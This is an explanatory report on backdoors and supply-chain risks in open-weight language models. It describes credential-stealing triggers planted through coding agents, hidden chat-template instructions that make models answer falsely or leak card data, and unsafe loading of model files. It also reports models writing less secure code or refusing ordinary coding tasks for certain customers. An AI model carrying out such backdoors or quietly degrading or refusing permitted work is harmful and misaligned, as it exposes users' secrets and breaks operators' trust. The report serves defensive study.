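### Models that steal credentials through an agent

On 6 October 2026, ProjectDiscovery, another security company, published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, which describes a backdoored model with 7 billion parameters that stole credentials through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Users can connect Codex CLI to open-weight models instead of OpenAI's own (Vaughan, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics*).

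slabb describes the experiment in a commentary, *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the trigger was the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot". When the phrase appeared, the model made the agent fetch and run a script from an outside address, and the script uploaded passwords and private keys from the project folder. The model otherwise behaved normally.

ProjectDiscovery trained about 43 million parameters, equal to 0.6 percent of the base model. Most of the effect came from the later layers, but when the researchers set the trained parameters there to zero, the backdoor still worked 77 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Removing the most suspicious part of this model would therefore have weakened the backdoor but not eliminated it.

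The "abliterated" models in ProjectDiscovery's title have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. The usual method finds a direction in the weights linked to refusal and subtracts it. ProjectDiscovery considers these models the most popular reason people download modified weights without checking them, and says Hugging Face has abliterated versions of most popular open models. An attacker could therefore offer a backdoored abliterated model, which people would already want, and would not need a misspelled name like Mithril's.

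Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and connecting it to an ordinary agent program called Pi. After the request "summarize today's meetings", the model output instructions for Pi to collect credentials and a record of the session and send them to an outside address. The printed example shows the model reading a file that held a dummy secret, but doesn't show the data being sent. An office worker might well type this trigger by accident, which makes the theft more likely but also easier for a tester to find.

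Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

The demonstrations on open models had these costs and success rates:

| Demonstration | Base model | Reported time and cost | Success rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT (Huynh and Hardouin) | GPT-J-6B | Not given | Not given |
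| BadSeek (sshh12) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 30 minutes on one graphics processor | "Reliable", no figure |
| Paxton-Fear (Digital Trends) | Not named | About an hour, under $100 | "Reliably", no figure |
| Linux kernel test (Mada) | Five models, 8 to 117 billion parameters | 14 minutes to a few hours, about $30 | 100% |
| Credential theft (slabb) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Under $50 | 100% |
| Credential theft (Chaos Labs) | Qwen3-0.6B | One day | Not given |

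These sums exclude the researchers' time and the cost of training the base model, which someone else had already paid. Even so, the cost is clearly too low to stop people from doing this. An attacker would probably find it harder to persuade others to install the altered copy, which the researchers did not try to do, apart from Mithril's brief upload.

### Why tools make a backdoor more dangerous

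In a chat window, a model's false statement or bad code does harm only if a person believes it or runs it. An agent program, also called a harness, runs some of the model's output as commands, so the model can read a file or send it somewhere without a person's help.

Permissions offer limited protection. Chaos Labs points out that they are a fixed policy about which files and operations the agent may use. But a coding agent has to read project files and run programs, and it often needs network access to fetch software. A theft can consist entirely of steps the policy allows, and the harness can't detect that the model has combined them for a bad purpose.

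Running the model on one's own machines keeps prompts away from its developer, but the agent may still be able to send files to any address on the internet. Cutting the network connection would prevent theft but not sabotage. sshh12 speculates that a backdoored model could damage equipment from inside an isolated military network.

An agent may also make it easier for an attacker to deliver the trigger. Hardly anyone would type "bonsoir, Elliot" into a chat window, but an agent reads documents, web pages and other people's code as it works, and an attacker might be able to put the phrase in one of them. Mada's backdoor would not need an attacker to plant the trigger, because the trigger is already part of the agent's task.

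The damage is also harder to undo. A team can delete a bad line of code before releasing its program, but if a key is stolen, the team has to notice the theft and replace the key before someone uses it.

### Does a backdoor survive further training?

Further training sometimes removes a backdoor. Examples that pair the trigger with a good answer train the model directly against the planted behaviour, while examples without the trigger change that behaviour only as a side effect.

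The follow-up to the 250-document experiment used examples that included the trigger. According to Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, 50 to 100 good examples made the backdoor much weaker, and with 2,000 it almost disappeared. The article's conclusion that companies' existing safety training would largely fix the problem is too optimistic, because writing such examples requires knowing the trigger, and ordinary safety data would contain a secret trigger only by luck.

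Results without such examples vary widely. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, a study of models that several parties train together, the backdoor still worked in 60 percent of cases after safety training. The pre-training experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues had similarly mixed results. The only attack that disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was the one that used a trigger to switch off refusals.

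One possible explanation is that safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This training conflicts with a backdoor that switches off refusals, but it may hardly affect one that adds a line to a program or makes an odd tool call. There is too little evidence to confirm this. sshh12, Mada and Chaos Labs do not report testing their models after further fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether those backdoors would survive if a company adapted the model to its own work.

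### Does it survive compression?

Compression rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, so a small change to a weight can vanish. With 4 bits there are 16 values, which are 0.02 apart if spread evenly from -0.15 to 0.15. Changing a weight from 0.050 to 0.055 then makes no difference after compression, because both round to 0.05, but changing it to 0.085 does, because 0.085 rounds to 0.09.

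This may be why none of the direct edits that Tanveer tested survived simulated 4-bit rounding. Fine-tuning, by contrast, usually changes many weights by small amounts. Some of those changes will cross a rounding boundary, so one can't tell whether the behaviour will survive without compressing the model and testing it with the trigger.

Mada's results come close to such a test. OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, and the kernel backdoor worked in it every time. But an adapter can stay separate from the compressed weights at full precision, and Mada does not report compressing a finished backdoored model. So a 4-bit model can have a working backdoor, but how often compression destroys one is still unknown.

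Compression could also help an attacker hide tampering. If someone noticed that a copy's weights differed from the original's, the uploader could blame rounding, as sshh12 points out. Rounding does explain the difference in most compressed copies.

### How far the results apply to official releases

In all the demonstrations on open models, outsiders altered a copy of a published model, such as Qwen, gpt-oss or Granite. The demonstrations are not evidence that Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other developer has put a backdoor in its own release. Adopters can avoid altered copies by downloading the official files and checking the hash, whichever country the developer is in.

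A developer could use the same methods even more easily, so the experiments rule out the argument that a backdoor in an official release would be too difficult to insert or would obviously degrade the model.

The high success rates also call for caution. The researchers tested with triggers they had chosen, while a defender would have to search without knowing what to look for. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and even the largest, with 117 billion, was far smaller than DeepSeek V3. Several of the experiments come from companies with a commercial interest. Mithril used PoisonGPT to promote a tool for proving where a model came from, and AISLE offers a security product that runs open models. This doesn't make their results wrong, but the 100 percent figures come from the companies themselves. sshh12 published the BadSeek weights and code so that others could check them.

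Readers have sometimes mistaken these demonstrations for discoveries of real backdoors. sshh12 wrote that nobody knows whether models like DeepSeek R1 contain backdoors. A commenter replied that open models "definitely" do and cited Anthropic's research, which showed only that Anthropic could build a backdoored model. Mada makes a similar mistake, writing that such an attack "has already happened in the wild" and citing PoisonGPT, which Mithril made and uploaded as a warning.

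## Do Chinese models write less secure code for certain users?

Three companies have tested unmodified Chinese models for a hidden weakness, and each found at least one model that wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain users. The American security firm CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. In 2026, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested four newer Chinese models, and the AI firm Hirundo tested one from Alibaba.

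Context-dependent degradation is worse output when a prompt mentions certain users or topics, whether intended or not. It would be a backdoor only if someone had planted it on purpose, and none of the three companies has shown that anyone did.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tests the full 671-billion-parameter R1 model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or hosted API, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not have caused the results.

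The test used 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task, the model received a system prompt, the standing instruction that an operator gives ahead of the user's request. It read "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and all but one of the 121 versions added a phrase such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The model attempted each task five times with each version, for a total of 30,250 prompts. The added phrases had no bearing on the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

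R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers when the prompt included no extra context, and in 27.2 percent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%".

Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 answers. If we treat these as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the result is barely statistically significant. This difference also seems to be the largest of 120, because CrowdStrike gives 50 percent as the upper limit. Even if none of the phrases had any effect, about two of the 120 would show an increase this large by chance.

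Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. CrowdStrike reports significantly worse code after mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. If the differences were random, phrases about a retailer or a carmaker would have been just as likely to stand out. Judging by its list of phrases, the team combined each place or group with about a dozen settings, which would give some 3,000 answers that mention Tibet. The average over all of those would be much stronger evidence than the single highest rate, but CrowdStrike published only the phrases, without a rate for each.

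Some individual answers had serious flaws. When the team asked for code in PHP, a web programming language, to process PayPal payments, R1 wrote a secure program. When they added that the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP. The response still included an assurance that the code followed "PayPal's best practices".

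In a follow-up, R1 built a complete website for a Uyghur group, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the versions, passwords had weak protection or none. CrowdStrike says a football fan club's website had milder flaws. It gives no count for either site.

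R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models nearly always complied. CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning traces, the text the model writes before its final answer. In some traces, R1 wrote that Falun Gong was "a sensitive group" and that it would focus on the technical side, then produced a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, but its final answer was only that it could not help.

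R1 openly refuses the task. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", although that name suggests something an outsider could use to shut a system down. The refusals show that a political topic can change how the weights respond to an ordinary coding task, with no filter involved.

The team found a similar bias in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and it was often stronger. DeepSeek made this smaller model by training Meta's Llama on answers from the full R1. The bias apparently passed into an American model through those answers, so other companies' models might acquire it too if they are trained on a Chinese model's output.

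### What Booz Allen's 130 percent measures

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports tests from May 2026 on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. News reports most often repeated its figure of a 130 percent rise in vulnerabilities for Qwen3-Coder.

According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, this figure comes from a test in which Booz Allen asked each model to build an internal admin console for managing user accounts, once for a generic user and once for a US government agency. In Booz Allen's standard wording, the two requests differed only by the phrase "for a United States federal agency" in the system prompt. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score was 2.3 times as high with that phrase. Booz Allen's chart labels the console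 an "example prompt", so the average may also include other tasks.

According to Booz Allen's webinar *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the score combines three checks: software that analyses code without running it, a review by a language model, and a search for known bad patterns. The report gives no formula for combining them, and the score is not the share of programs that had a flaw. A score 2.3 times as high could therefore mean more flaws, more serious flaws or both.

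Booz Allen's charts also show how often each model refused mock US government tasks that concerned China:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Average refusal rate on tasks about China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

ThreatCluster's *Kucoin Chinese AI Models Create Security Risks for US Code Development* attributes the 20 percent change to MiniMax, which leaves the 5 percent change for DeepSeek, but it is a news summary and not a strong source. Booz Allen claims that three of the four Chinese models wrote worse code for the US government. It counts the model with the 5 percent change as one of the three, though its charts have no margins of error. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and its code had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models,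 including Claude.

It is hard to tell how many programs these percentages are based on. Booz Allen counts 3,389 test runs in its technical appendix, also titled *What's in America's Code?*, but says it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities "due to refusals". Refusals probably don't account for all the missing scores. No score is given for 70 percent of all runs, but the refusal rates in the table average only about 35 percent, even though those tasks were about subjects likely to provoke a refusal. Some runs probably contained no new code to score, such as those in which the model had to find flaws in an existing program.

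Five models, eight tasks and 27 versions of the system prompt also make 1,080 combinations in English alone, so some combinations must have had no scored answer. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. If the 130 percent comes from the console task alone, it is based on at most 15 programs of each kind, and a few unusually bad ones could have raised the average considerably.

Booz Allen also told the models that they were writing code for a central government agency of the People's Republic of China, but it did not publish the scores for that prompt, which would be the most useful comparison. Qwen3-Coder may write longer programs with more features for any government, and so make more mistakes. If its code for the Chinese government was just as bad, the result would not be specific to the United States.

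Some of the report's wording is stronger than its evidence. Booz Allen calls the flaws "highly obfuscated" and says standard scanners missed them, but its scoring used a common scanner, Semgrep. In the webinar, the researchers describe the flaws as ordinary ones, such as weak cryptography and openings for SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form. They compare the code to a castle wall that has weak mortar but no secret gate. The report says "we do not have proof" that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally.

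The refusal results are also less uniform than Booz Allen claims. Its researchers wrote similar tasks about China and Russia, such as detecting Chinese or Russian hackers, to see whether a model objected to security work in general. According to the appendix, every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". But Booz Allen's chart shows that DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8 percent of the tasks about China.

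### Testing Qwen3-Coder with real attacks

Hirundo tested whether the code could be hacked, which is a better measure than a score from a judge. The company repeatedly asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a secret (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). The task comes from BaxBench, a public benchmark by ETH Zurich and LogicStar that runs each program and attacks it. A program counted as hackable if at least one attack worked.

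The model built 190 programs for a US defence contractor, 190 for a Chinese defence contractor and 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group. It also built 190 with no customer named and 190 for a football fan club, as neutral cases.

Uren (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the programs written for the US contractor and 59 percent of those written for the Chinese one. Uren calls this difference of 11 percentage points, or 19 percent in relative terms, statistically significant. With 190 programs for each contractor, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 21 points, so the true gap could be trivial or about twice as large as the one Hirundo measured. The two percentages also can't show whether the model did worse than usual for the US contractor or better than usual for the Chinese one.

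Hirundo's other main results use different measures and comparisons. For the Hong Kong group, it reports that programs were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. For the US contractor, it reports that asking for secure code did not help, and that 27 percent more of the programs were hackable than for a neutral customer given the same instruction. That test used 70 programs for the contractor and 140 for neutral customers. With several customers, two kinds of flaw and more than one possible comparison, a company has many chances to find gaps and an incentive to publicize the largest.

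Some of the hackable programs may also have been too faulty for anyone to use. BaxBench's own ranking includes only programs that pass a full check of whether they work, but Hirundo attacked every program that ran, because most of what this small model wrote would have failed that check.

Hirundo then altered the model with a method it calls behavioural unlearning, which is meant to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Hirundo reports that all three gaps disappeared and that the altered model built working programs on ten other tasks as often as the original did. Anyone can download the altered version.

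CrowdStrike had already run R1's weights without DeepSeek's servers and shown that the weakness is in the weights, though Luria presents Hirundo's result as the first proof. What Hirundo adds is that a change aimed at political content also removed a difference in security, which suggests that the two are connected. But further training can change many things at once, including how strongly a model reacts to any customer's name. Hirundo could have checked for this by using the same method to remove an unrelated topic and testing whether the difference remained.

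A gap that disappears in a sample of this size may still exist. With 190 programs for each customer, the margin of error for the gap is about 10 percentage points in each direction, so a remaining gap of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Judges, refusals and repeat tests

CrowdStrike used a language model as a judge to rate all of R1's answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person checked 85 of the ratings and found that the judge identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller, so the 9 percent error rate does not by itself undermine the 8.2-point difference. But errors that depend on the topic could create a difference where none existed, for example if the judge tended to rate programs more harshly when they were full of references to Tibet. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge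 or the person who checked its ratings saw the added phrase. Hirundo's test avoids this problem because it attacks the running program, and the attack works or fails regardless of the customer's name.

Refusals can distort the results even with a perfect judge. Suppose a model writes 19 vulnerable programs in answer to 100 requests. With a sensitive phrase added, it refuses 45 of the requests, all of which it would have answered securely. The same 19 vulnerable programs now make up 35 percent of the 55 answers. Real refusals are unlikely to be so lopsided, but a study that scores only the answers it receives, as Booz Allen's did, needs to show that the refused requests were similar to the rest. CrowdStrike does not explain how it counted refusals.

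Booz Allen also tested some models with longer descriptions of the user, which differed in more than nationality. The neutral engineer was told only to build the project, while the American one worked for a defence contractor, had to meet government security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". Any difference in the code written for those two could come from the request for secure code. The 130 percent figure does not have this problem, because only the short phrase about a federal agency changed.

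A European researcher objected that real developers don't tell a model who their employer is. Booz Allen's researchers replied in the webinar that many do, especially at start-ups working on government contracts. They have a point, and a coding tool's system prompt might also name the company that uses it.

All three firms benefit commercially from alarming results. CrowdStrike sells security software, and Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen, which wants Chinese models banned from US government use, sells AI evaluation. Hirundo has the most direct interest because it sells a fix for the problem it reports. Luria describes the two earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors", although Booz Allen said it had seen no backdoors in the code.

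Replicating the three studies independently would help more than speculating about motives. No academic replication of any of them seems to exist yet, and no failed attempt seems to have been published. Hirundo's test comes closest, since a different team using a different measure also found that Qwen3-Coder did worse for an American customer. But it doesn't confirm the 130 percent figure, because Hirundo's figure was 19 percent and compared the American customer with a Chinese one instead of a neutral one.

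Booz Allen's tasks included the same PayPal program that CrowdStrike used, and its phrases included the same financial institution in Tibet, but it published no score for that combination. Such a score could have shown whether DeepSeek V4-Pro had the weakness CrowdStrike found in R1.

### How secure is the code that everyone else gets?

Even the best results in these tests were poor. Attacks broke into 59 percent of the programs that Qwen3-Coder wrote for the Chinese contractor. Uren points out that anyone using such code would need other safeguards.

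American models also write plenty of insecure code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) describes a test by DryRun Security, which sells code reviews. The company asked agents running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to build two applications, and gave the agents no advice on security. Of the 30 batches of work the agents submitted, 26 contained at least one vulnerability. In both applications, all three agents left sensitive operations open to people who had not logged in.

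R1 made a similar mistake on the Uyghur website. Such a flaw is therefore not in itself a sign of sabotage. Only a higher rate of such flaws for some users than for others would suggest a bias.

The broadest comparison of ordinary code security does not favour closed models over open ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) covers 32 models from seven families, five of them open-weight, and looks for code that works but fails a security test. Newer models wrote safer code, but no family eliminated the problem. The gap between working code and secure code narrowed significantly in every open-weight family, while the gap for Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro was as wide as earlier work had reported for Llama. Smaller models usually wrote less secure code than the largest model in the same family.

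As far as the published summary shows, the researchers did not tell the models who the customer was, so these tests can't confirm or refute a bias against particular users. The results suggest that a company could improve code security more by choosing a newer or bigger model than by choosing a closed one. The researchers advise developers to repeat their security checks every time they change models, because an upgrade does not always help.

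### Sabotage or side effect?

A developer could have trained a model to write weaker code for Tibetans or for the US government, but the results don't look much like the deliberate backdoors that researchers have built. Mada's models added their planted line to every answer about the Linux kernel and to no others. R1's rate of vulnerable code, by contrast, rose from 19 to 27.2 percent. To exploit the flaws, an attacker would still have to find out which programs came from the model and what was wrong with each one. The invalid PHP would also be a strange choice for a saboteur, because the customer would notice at once that it didn't work.

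The small size of the effect does not rule out sabotage. Someone who only wanted a rival's software to be a little worse on average might prefer a slight bias because it would be easy to deny.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to produce insecure code, and suggests an accidental cause. China's interim rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity. DeepSeek may have added training to meet these requirements, and R1 may have learned from it to associate words such as "Falun Gong" and "Uyghurs" with something bad. When one of those words appears in the system prompt, the association could affect the whole answer, including the code.

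CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour unexpectedly changes how it behaves elsewhere. In the experiment it cites, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. This makes a link in the opposite direction, from political training to insecure code, plausible, but CrowdStrike did not test it on R1 and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

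The content rules explain the refusals well. In one of Booz Allen's examples, DeepSeek V4-Pro noted in its reasoning trace that China bans Falun Gong and concluded that it would be better to decline. Kimi K2.5 cited Chinese law in English. The rules explain the insecure code less well. Kimi presumably had political training too, since it refused about a third of the tasks on China, yet its code was no worse for a US agency. A US federal agency is also not a forbidden subject in China the way Tibetan independence is. The side-effect explanation would cover Booz Allen's results only if the political training made a model hostile to the American government in general. Hirundo's result gives this some support, because removing the political alignment also removed the gap for the US contractor.

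Booz Allen's researchers describe distraction as another possible mechanism. When they mentioned a federal agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. In one example, MiniMax M2.5 quoted a rule against helping with military systems, but wrote the code anyway and tried to load six software packages that don't exist. The rule was general and did not mention China. Distraction is hard to check for Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest increase, because Booz Allen could see only part of its reasoning.

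Many Chinese models activate different parts of the network for different inputs. The researchers also suggest that developers could use this design to steer a model, but they say they have no evidence of it and that many models from other countries work the same way. CrowdStrike's results count against this as a general explanation, because the smaller R1, which is based on Llama 70B, uses its whole network for every input and showed the same bias.

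More results from Western models would help to separate these explanations. CrowdStrike tested two Western open models with all 121 versions of the prompt but published their vulnerability rates only for the plain one. Claude's 18 percent improvement is therefore the only published figure for how a political or national phrase affects a Western model's code, and it concerns the government of the model's own country. Both companies also requested code for the Islamic State, which American developers have good reason to train their models to avoid, but neither has published the results for Western models. If those models also write less secure code for the group, insecure code may be a common side effect of training a model to respond negatively to a group, in China or elsewhere.

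## Which files and code around the weights can attack the machine that loads them?

A malicious file in the download can do harm while the computer is still loading the model, whereas a model that writes insecure code does harm only after someone runs that code. The file can copy any password or key that the user's account can read, then let the model start as usual.

Attacks in the programs and configuration files around the weights don't depend on what the model learned in training. They are also easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because an engineer can read these files.

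### Pickle and safetensors

For years, developers mostly published weights in pickle, Python's own format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data, and Python has to carry them out to load the file.

In outline, an ordinary load begins with Python creating an empty table. Python then reads one instruction that names a function from PyTorch, the library most developers use to build models, and another that calls the function with the size and position of one block of numbers. The function returns the block, and Python stores it in the table under a label such as "layer 1". Python repeats this for every block.

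The instruction that names a function is dangerous because it can name almost any function on the machine, including one that starts another program. If an attacker has added such a call, Python runs it during loading, with the permissions of the person loading the file. The remaining instructions can still load the real weights, so the user gets a working model and notices nothing. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to call functions outside an approved list. Older versions and other loading software may not have this protection.

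Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists each block of numbers with its label, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the numbers. The loading program can check that each block's position fits its shape and then copy the bytes into memory. For example, a block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must occupy 33,554,432 bytes. The program never looks up or calls a function. However, Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights, because such a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers.

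Even a file that holds only data can be dangerous if the program that reads it has a serious bug. In early 2024, researchers at Databricks and Cisco Talos reported such bugs in how llama.cpp read GGUF files. A file with false sizes could make the program write outside the memory it had reserved, which an attacker can sometimes use to run code.

### Python code from the repository

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, contains code for many types of network. A developer who invents a new type can put the Python code for it in the model's repository, the folder that holds the release on Hugging Face. The user has to turn on an option called trust_remote_code before that code can run.

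Transformers first downloads the configuration and looks up the type of network. If it has no code for that type, it downloads and runs the Python file named in the configuration. That code builds the empty network, and Transformers fills it with the weights.

Once Transformers runs a model's Python file, that file can do anything the user can do on the machine, even if the weights are in safetensors format. Transformers can't let the file build the neural network while blocking it from reading passwords. Unless the user pins a version, a later load may fetch a newer file than the one an engineer checked.

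The official releases from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi all use safetensors, but only Kimi's ask for remote code:

| Release | Weight format | Do the loading instructions turn on remote code? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Safetensors | No |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Safetensors | No |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Safetensors | Yes |
| Kimi-K3 | Safetensors | Yes |

The pages for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* and *Kimi-K2.5* both have the label "custom_code". For users of vLLM, a popular serving program, vLLM's *Kimi K3* and *Kimi K2.5* recommend commands that include the option to run such code. A developer with a new type of network often has no other way to make it run at once, so the custom code is not a sign of bad intent. The code can also be short enough to read. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an older Kimi release, includes a Python configuration file of 212 lines. The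 file's name contains "deepseek", presumably because Kimi K2 borrowed DeepSeek's type of network.

The loading instructions on Qwen's page don't mention remote code. DeepSeek doesn't ask for it either, but its V4 Pro repository has folders named "encoding" and "inference". The encoding folder contains Python scripts that turn a conversation into the text the model receives. These scripts don't run when Transformers loads the weights. A programmer has to import them, and they can then do anything on the machine that other Python code can.

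### When users refuse remote code and it runs anyway

Many companies forbid staff to turn on trust_remote_code. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that made this refusal ineffective.

The most widespread flaw was in Transformers itself. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and the ordinary loading command would run it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives an invented example of a typical victim in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace Transformers via config injection*. An engineer obeys her employer's ban on remote code but loses her cloud and server keys when she loads a new finance model with a command that engineers use every day.

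According to a report on longform.social, the flaw affected versions from 4.56.0, released in August 2025, until Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0 on 3 March 2026. Hugging Face did not announce the fix, and Pluto Security disclosed the flaw only on 4 June, so for three months users had no particular reason to update. Even after the fix, vulnerable versions received 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about a quarter of all installations of the library, according to the report.

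Transformers 5.2.0 had a related flaw in the code for LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. ZeroPath found that a value in the model's own configuration file could override a user's refusal of remote code. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, had a similar problem before version 0.38.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* explains that the library checked for remote code when it downloaded a model, not when it loaded the code. In one case it checked one repository and then ran code from another.

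vLLM's code for two model families, the Chinese Kimi K2.5 and the American Nemotron VL, always turned on remote code for some components, even if the user had turned it off. vLLM's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in NemotronVL and KimiK25 bypasses user security opt-out* (2026) disclosed the flaw in March 2026. It affected versions from 0.10.1 onwards, and version 0.18.0 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8 out of 10. The mistake was vLLM's, not Moonshot's or NVIDIA's, and an attacker would still have needed a victim to load a malicious repository.

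Zero Day Initiative's *oobabooga text-generation-webui trust_remote_code Reliance on Untrusted Inputs Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a flaw in text-generation-webui, a program for chatting with models on one's own computer. Anyone who could reach the program over a network could exploit its handling of the trust_remote_code setting to run code on the machine, without needing an account. The developer has since released a fix.

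These flaws limit how much protection the choice of file format gives. Even if a release used safetensors and had no Python files, an attacker could still have compromised the machine through the model's configuration, a page of text that most engineers would have considered harmless. Updating the serving software fixed each flaw, regardless of which country the model came from.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

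The chat template in a GGUF file is usually written in Jinja2, a language that can test conditions and repeat steps. Serving software runs the template for every request.

Serving software can let a template run commands on the machine if it runs the template without a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents a program from reaching the rest of the computer. In 2024, Patrick Peng found this flaw in llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp. The developers fixed it in version 0.2.72.

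A sandbox doesn't stop a template from giving the model hidden instructions, because templates are designed to add text. On 9 July 2025, Fogel described such an attack for the company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. Pillar changed only the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and left the weights alone. The model told jokes and answered general questions normally, but it added a malicious script when a user asked for a web page.

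Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, then tested the method on 18 models from seven families. Their altered template follows a simple rule:

*If the user's latest message contains the trigger: prompt = hidden instruction + normal prompt*

*Otherwise: prompt = normal prompt*

The hidden instruction goes at the top, above the operator's own, where models are trained to give text the most authority. Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so a behavioural test can detect a difference only if it includes the trigger.

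In the main test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the trigger. The share of correct answers hardly changed unless the altered template and the trigger came together:

| Model family | Correct answers, original template, no trigger | Correct answers, altered template with trigger |
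|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 89.4% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 91.4% | 25.3% |
| Mistral | 85.7% | 16.1% |
| Aya Expanse (Cohere) | 95.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemma (Google) | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 88.6% | 19.5% |
| Average of the 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Qwen was the most resistant, but it still got three quarters of the questions wrong. In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a certain web address, which appeared in about 90 percent of triggered answers and none of the others. The results changed little when three of the models were run in four different serving programs.

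The attack works because models follow instructions. Fogel and colleagues found models that follow instructions more faithfully were easier to attack this way, though they don't claim to have shown causation. If following instructions more faithfully does make models easier to attack, newer models may be more exposed than older ones.

The researchers also gave an altered copy of Qwen3-14B control of a web browser and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server before completing the purchase. It sent nothing in three trials without a checkout. Four trials is a small sample, and larger tests with agents gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office and banking tasks, the hidden instruction succeeded in 69 percent of triggered attempts with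 gpt-oss-20b and 61 percent with a Mistral model, but only 19 percent with Qwen3-8B. The researchers attribute Qwen's lower rate partly to its long reasoning, which sometimes used up the space for an answer before the model could act.

The attack adds fewer than ten lines to a template, and Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing a downloaded template with the developer's original. This is a good check when an original exists, but DeepSeek states that V4 Pro comes with Python scripts and no Jinja template. If a GGUF conversion of that model contains a template, someone other than DeepSeek must have written it, and an adopter would have to judge it with no original to compare it against.

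Users should also read the template in the file they download, because Hugging Face may display a different one. A repository often contains several GGUF files, and in 2025 Pillar found that the website displayed only the first file's template. Hugging Face replied on 13 June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for choosing trustworthy models.

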